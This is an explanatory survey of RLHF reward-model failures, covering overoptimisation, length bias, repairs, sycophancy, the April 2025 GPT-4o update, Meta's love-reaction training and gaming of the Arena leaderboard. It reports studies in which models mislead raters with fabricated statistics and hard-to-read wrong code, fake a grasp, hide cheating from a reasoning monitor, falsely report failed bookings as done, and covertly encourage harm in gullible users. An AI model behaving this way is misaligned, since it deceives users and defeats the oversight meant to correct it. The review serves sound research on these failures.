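Other errors in the reward model can help the policy reach the best answer. Suppose an excellent answer has a true reward of 1, a decent one 0.8 and everything else −1, and that the policy gives them probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is −0.62. Each answer's weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the decent one, more than 17 times as fast. The policy settles on the decent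 answer and can stay there for a very long time, because the excellent one has become rarer and is now only 0.2 better than average. If the reward model wrongly scores the decent answer at −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one.

By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. The familiar one is a bad output that scores higher than the best. The other is a bad output with a middling score, which can stall training just as the decent answer did. Robometer's error resembles the second kind, since wrong-drawer attempts scored a little below successes.

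Shang and colleagues also applied this to instruction-following tasks in which each answer had to meet two requirements. A model given half marks for each requirement could learn only the easier one, while a model rewarded only for complete answers learned both. This happened when one requirement was much easier at the start, though in some such cases half marks worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

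### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

If only some errors matter, a test that ignores the harmless ones should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues built such a test, which ignores a wrong ranking when the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models against 13 different reward models and measured the gain using another reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain never reached 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A developer who chooses a reward model by benchmark score therefore learns rather little about what will happen in training.

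A more striking mismatch comes from generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers and write a verdict, in some cases after writing out their reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared reasoning judges with verdict-only judges on short stories. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices, and then trained story-writing policies on the smaller judges' verdicts.

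The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak according to the gold judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the peak was 961 Elo points for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 803 for the one trained with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead would win about 71% of the time.

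The results after the peak are more worrying. Training had raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%, but by the end of the run, the policy trained with it had fallen to 501 points, below the 542 for a policy trained with the original judge. A developer who stopped at the peak would still have done better with the trained judge. Raychev and colleagues also found that a half-trained reasoning judge could produce a better policy than the fully trained, more accurate one.

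These results do not establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating correct verdicts, so the training method could be responsible. The gold judge was a verdict-only model, so the verdict-only judges may have shared some of its errors and benefited from them. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The evidence against relying on accuracy is stronger, because the team measured accuracy and policy quality against the same gold judge and the two measures still conflicted.

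Reward model accuracy seems to be a more useful measure when the test cases differ from the training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between reward accuracy in unfamiliar situations and the success of the trained policy in simulated robot tasks. Robot tasks are much narrower than free text, where it is harder to predict which unfamiliar outputs a policy will produce.

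### Removing the effects of length and style

The most direct way to correct a length bias is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until answers that were longer than their rivals by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, won as often as they lost.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard and balanced | Correlation of score with length, standard and balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
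| Stack | 70.0%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

Balancing worked very well on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and simulated raters preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed nearly all the reward model's accuracy along with the bias. On RLCD the bias remained, and raters preferred the new policy's answers only 44% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for length during reinforcement learning did no better. With the penalty, training failed to raise the reward on two of the datasets, and the win rate on RLCD was again 44%.

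More recent methods change what the reward model learns. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length and style, and trains the score to ignore the latter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) develops another approach, training on pairs of equally good answers. When one answer in a pair is longer, the correct gap between their scores is still zero, so the comparison pushes the model to give length no weight. The paper selects the ties that should most reduce reliance on such features.

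A developer can also ask raters why they chose an answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses these reasons to steer the reward towards the features the raters cared about. Adding comparisons without reasons improved standard reward models only slightly before they plateaued, which the paper attributes to the new data reinforcing the same spurious features. However, collecting reasons for every comparison is expensive.

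All these methods face the problem that length is sometimes related to quality, so a reward model that ignores it entirely may also ignore some of what makes an answer good. Methods that target a particular feature also don't prevent the policy from exploiting a different one.

Luo and colleagues had better results with a repair that removes only the undeserved credit. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and scored the new images with Robometer. In these images, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer looked as though nothing had happened. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as with the simulator's own record. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged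 the other drawers.

This requires a simulator in which objects can be put back. A text equivalent would be to delete an apology and score what remains. That is easy enough, but padding is harder to delete because it is mixed in with the content.

### Training on the policy's own exploits

A developer can let the policy find the features it will exploit instead of guessing them in advance. In adversarial training, the policy searches for outputs that the reward model overrates, the reward model trains on these outputs as negative examples, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, APO, as a game in which the policy tries to raise its score while the reward model adapts to the policy's current outputs. Another method trains a separate auditor on the reward model's internal representations to tell exploits from good outputs.

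This approach is appealing because the new training examples come from where the reward model is weakest. Singhal and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for adding negative examples. They paired the losing answer from each comparison with a winning answer to a different prompt, and labelled the off-topic answer as worse. Adding these pairs halved the correlation between score and length on WebGPT to 0.35, with no loss of accuracy. But no policy had searched for those examples, and the policy trained on the new reward model did no better on WebGPT than the standard one. Wang and colleagues give no measurements for APO, so it remains unclear how much a real adversary helps.

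Adversarial training also needs a way to tell exploits from improvements. A high-scoring output unlike the training data might be either, and if the reward model learns to mark down everything unusual, it will penalise real improvements. Human labels would distinguish the two, but APO is attractive partly because it avoids collecting them in every round.

Even with correct labels, the policy may only become better at hiding bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe coding experiments in which a second model checked the policy's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once the developers trained against this monitor, policies could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning. Likewise, training against a reward model that penalises obvious padding could produce padding that the reward model doesn't detect.

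### Letting the reward model see inside the policy

Retraining a whole reward model at every step of reinforcement learning takes too much computation. Huang and colleagues propose a method that needs less, R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. They expected this to help because the hidden states differed between exploits and normal answers. When they sorted a policy's responses by hand, the hidden states had an average similarity of 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

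R2M adds a small module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's summary of the response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to each prompt, treats the higher one as preferred, and trains only the module and the reward model's final scoring layer on these pairs. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as a policy's responses become more alike.

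| Llama 3 8B policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Standard reward model | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |

A language model judged these answers against those of a fixed opponent. R2M's answers were also shorter than those from standard training. On 1,024 held-out comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

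It is less clear that R2M prevents exploitation, because it labels its new training pairs with its own scores. If the reward model favours apologies, the top-scoring response will often be apologetic, and the update will treat it as correct. Wang and colleagues note that training only on self-generated rewards, without outside human preferences, often fails to produce a reliable judge. Huang and colleagues prove that the upper bound on error is lower for R2M than for a standard reward model, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the part of the bound that comes from the policy's drift is the same for both. They don't test whether R2M fixes the apology problem they use to motivate it.

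### Fresh ratings on current outputs

Collecting new ratings avoids this circularity. If the policy has started to apologise in every answer, raters who dislike this can give those answers lower ratings, and the next reward model can learn from them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicted large gains from repeating this process, but they did not run the experiment.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran iterated RLHF with simulated raters. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the outputs of a 410-million-parameter policy on 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it.

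Overoptimisation shrank and the gold reward rose from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. One likely reason is that once every answer contains an apology, comparisons between current answers cannot show whether apologies are good, while older ratings still can. Keeping all the ratings also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of the improvement may have come from having more ratings rather than newer ones.

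The other choice was where to start the policy in each round. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable option. A policy carried over from the previous round often never recovered from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved. Once a policy has stopped producing normal answers, reinforcement learning has little to reward. But restarting means that each round has to repeat the useful progress of the one before, and Wolf and colleagues found that it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

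These models were very small, and the gold model labelled every round by the same standard, which human raters might not manage as the answers become harder to tell apart. Still, of the four kinds of repair, collecting fresh ratings has the best evidence that it reduces overoptimisation itself. It is also the only one that requires paying raters again in every round.

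## When the raters themselves are misled

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. This worked well for tasks that people can judge by eye. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen and misled the people judging the clips.

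A reward model that overrates apologies mispredicts the raters' judgements, and the raters can correct it as soon as they see the results. The grasping robot's reward model gave the fake grasp a high score, which was an accurate prediction because the raters approved of it.

Making such a reward model better at predicting ratings doesn't help. Suppose that before training the robot grasps the object in 5% of attempts, fakes a grasp in 20% and visibly misses in the rest. Raters approve of 95% of real grasps, 90% of fake ones and 5% of misses, and the reward model predicts these rates perfectly. The average score is 0.265. Under the simplified training rule from Shang and colleagues, the weight on real grasps grows at a rate of 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.265) = 0.034 and the weight on fake ones at 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.265) = 0.127. The weight on fake grasps grows almost four times as fast because the robot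 starts out faking four times as often as it grasps, and fakes score nearly as well.

Collecting fresh ratings, the best-supported way to repair a reward model, wouldn't help either, because the same people watching through the same camera would approve of the fake grasp again. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

### Wrong answers that look right

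Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead people in a similar way. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

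For the questions, the team trained one policy against a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model trained on users' votes on Arena. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that raters mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a program only if it passed the two simplest tests.

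The team then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The team paid more for correct judgements, and none of the raters knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
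|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. For programs, approval and the raters' error rate rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, raters did worse than chance.

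The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented better evidence. One answer about open-access journals included fabricated statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so raters had to rely on running their own tests. One such program passed all the rater's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but raters could easily spot its mistake. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

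The programming result is the least surprising, because the team designed that reward to imitate the raters' habits. The two question-answering rewards came from ordinary human judgements, and both had the same effect. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, they became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the flawed reward seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, though, and raters given more than a few minutes might have caught more errors.

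### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

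"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings could be a cause of sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the study used these labels to predict which answer raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

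Optimisation had mixed effects. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. Assistants that could identify the real poet often repeated the user's mistake. This became less common under best-of-n sampling with the reward model used to train Claude 2, but more common during reinforcement learning against the same model.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to each of a set of common misconceptions from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic answer only 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the answers was truthful. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was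 available.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy better or worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under the ideal KL-penalised policy, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

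(average of exp(k × reward) over agreeing responses) / (average of exp(k × reward) over correcting responses)

where k is 1/β, as in Gans's example, and both averages are taken under the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 55% of the time. A reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry then scores agreement higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 7.4, and the optimised policy agrees 65% of the time. At β = 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time. This happens even though the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and the raters have only a slight bias.

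When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter, but strong optimisation also depends on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 1. Agreement scores lower on average, so weak optimisation (k = 1) reduces its odds by 9%, but stronger optimisation (k = 5) multiplies them by almost 8. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

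Raters may favour whichever response agrees with the user, so collecting opinions from both sides of an issue doesn't remove the bias towards agreement. But agreement can score lower on average if raters slightly favour it in most comparisons and firmly reject it in the worst cases. For example, if raters chose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, its average log-odds would be 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11.

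Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts that contained false beliefs. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts, so mixed results like those for Claude 2 are to be expected.

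Preference ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, and present in every model with further training. But further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

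Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with misconceptions they hold themselves. The researchers did not test this, but companies had already trained chatbots on ratings from their own users.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

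OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

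OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

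The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users like sycophantic answers, training on their ratings will make the model more sycophantic, and the change will look like an improvement in a trial based on ratings.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. It did not publish the weight it gave each reward or the results of training without the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

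### Optimising for hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Users did this for about one response in a thousand. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and only the weight on predicted love differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

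| Weight on predicted love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also started saying goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

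The reward model predicted users' behaviour very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of love reactions, and when Han and colleagues optimised against it, real users left more of them. The team had also made sure that the reward model did not favour long answers, and answer length barely changed. But love reactions were a better measure of how warmly a conversation ended than of how useful the chatbot had been.

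The benefit was also small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The lower helpfulness score may mean that what earns a heart conflicts with being helpful, or that a higher weight on love left less room to improve helpfulness. Han and colleagues favour the second explanation, and report that love and helpfulness generally went together.

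### Manipulating a small share of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

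In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

An average rating can't reveal this behaviour, because 98% of users see a normal assistant. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed it too. Paid raters offer some protection, since a model usually has no information about who will rate it and can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. A model can behave this way without seeking reward, because it only has to learn which responses go with which cues.

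Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

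The team designed artificial users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real users would do so. But it shows that a model can find and exploit such users even if they are rare, using an optimisation method that the team considered fairly weak.

### Advice that people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophantic advice affects people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on almost 12,000 prompts. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had decided the poster was wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

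The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a response that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers compared with the critical one.

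| Measure | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

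People preferred the sycophantic responses, rating them 9–15% higher for quality, trusting the source more, and being 13% more willing to ask the chatbot for advice again. A developer who collected these ratings would conclude that endorsing users makes advice better. Participants' judgements did not change significantly when the tone was neutral instead of warm, or when they were told that the advice came from an AI. They trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

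The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions straight after the advice and didn't follow up on what they did. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so being less willing to apologise was probably a worse outcome. This is less clear for the real conflicts, where the chatbot heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but the preference they found is the kind of bias that optimisation amplifies.

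### More raters and better-equipped raters

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more accurate if their errors are independent and each person is right more often than not. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. But when an output misleads most people, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Optimisation against ratings tends to find outputs that mislead most people.

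Independent raters are probably still better than users who rate answers to their own questions, because they may not share the user's misconception. Sharma and colleagues asked independent crowdworkers to choose between a response that corrected a misconception and a persuasive, sycophantic one. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so better-informed people might have done better.

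Expertise and extra time do not always protect raters from being misled. The people who judged arguments for Wen and colleagues' first reward model had no time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled later raters. However, those judges saw arguments written by people and GPT-4, not by a policy that had learned to exploit the raters. Unhurried experts might therefore do better if they judged the optimised policy's own outputs.

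Help is most useful when it gives raters information they lack, as the white lines did in the robot task. For programs, a tool could generate harder tests, since the trained model's programs passed the easy ones. Researchers have also tried having one model criticise another's answer, or having two models debate in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that optimisation produces.

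### Asking later

Some mistakes become obvious with time. A user who has just been told that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up, but would not do so after finding at the airport that there is no booking. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not report how well this worked in either of its two accounts of the update.

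Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to model than an immediate reaction. A user may have read hundreds of responses before giving a later rating, and that single rating doesn't show which of them mattered.

A delay also helps only if the user finds out what went wrong. Someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may still be grateful for the chatbot's support a year later. Measuring whether people return could even make sycophancy worse, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses made people more willing to return. Williams and colleagues tested a short delay in a setting where simulated users tried something harmful, such as smoking, and then continued the conversation. The users had enjoyed the activity and gave better ratings, so the model learned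 to encourage it.

### Checks that do not rely on approval

Where someone can verify the answer, a developer can reward correctness directly, which worked for Wen and colleagues. Most advice can't be verified this way, but developers can still test for particular faults. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants for feedback on the same argument several times, changing only whether the user claimed to like it. If the feedback is more positive when the user claims to like the argument, the assistant is being sycophantic, and testers can detect this without judging how good the argument is. Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and allow behaviour problems to block a release, even when user trials look good.

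A developer can also correct the reward by subtracting a penalty from responses that agree with a false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. Among policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the right penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary optimised policy. In the example where raters chose agreement 55% of the time, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the raters' bias. But the developer must be able to detect agreement and know which beliefs are false. A policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the evidence on the user's side. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty in training, although earlier work found that a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

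Examining the model's internal activations has been less successful so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Such probes had detected flawed code almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write it, but on programs from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

Any test can also miss a fault that appears only in certain conversations. To catch a model that manipulates 2% of users, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting its responses to the kinds of prompts it was trained on, because those contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the developer has those prompts, so an outside auditor would need its help.

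## Public crowd scores as targets: chatbot leaderboards and Community Notes

A reward model is usually private, and only its developer optimises against it. Some aggregate ratings are public, though, and people who had no part in designing them have strong reasons to raise their own scores. Chatbot Arena and X's Community Notes both use such ratings. Companies want their chatbots at the top of the Arena leaderboard, and people who write fact-checking notes on X want readers to see their notes. Both systems have released enough data for outsiders to study the results.

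### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Shapira and colleagues suspect that having voters judge answers to their own prompts makes sycophancy worse. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as a developer does for a reward model, but with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each answer. On the usual Elo scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. The fit accounts for the strength of each opponent, so a chatbot gains little from beating weak ones.

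### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can optimise against the leaderboard without training on its votes. It can enter several versions of a model under code names and release the one that scores highest, which is best-of-n selection applied to whole models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found 27 private model versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March, but none from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

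Even if several versions of a model are identical, the highest of their scores will on average be too high, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would on average be about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high.

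Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. Its reply points out that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena also objects to a simulation in the paper, in which the size of the gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers chose. The paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena says that any company may test multiple versions if there is capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, as several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena's leaderboard.

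Arena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. But versions of a model also differ in ways that affect votes. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. If any of that gap reflects a real difference, it will persist in fresh votes. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but that is true only if whatever wins votes is an improvement.

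Companies can also train on the Arena data they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

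### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this score put the model above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

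The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement that Willison also reproduces, they said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They changed the policy and added the public version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

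Tuning for conversation apparently won the model a lot of votes. It is less clear whether the tuning made the model worse at anything, because the ranks compare the two versions only by votes and the versions may have differed in other ways. The immediate harm was to people who chose a model from the leaderboard and then downloaded a different version from the one ranked.

### Style control

The operators had known for some time that presentation wins votes. In August 2024 they introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

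log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages each have one such term. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates γ for each feature along with the scores, and the leaderboard ranks models by score alone.

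Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. This means that a model with a one-unit advantage on the normalised length scale would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal model. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

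The method can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. Once longer answers no longer raise a model's score, a company can still raise it with cheerful ones, and after that with some other feature. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena also controlled for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Maverick dropped in rank, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

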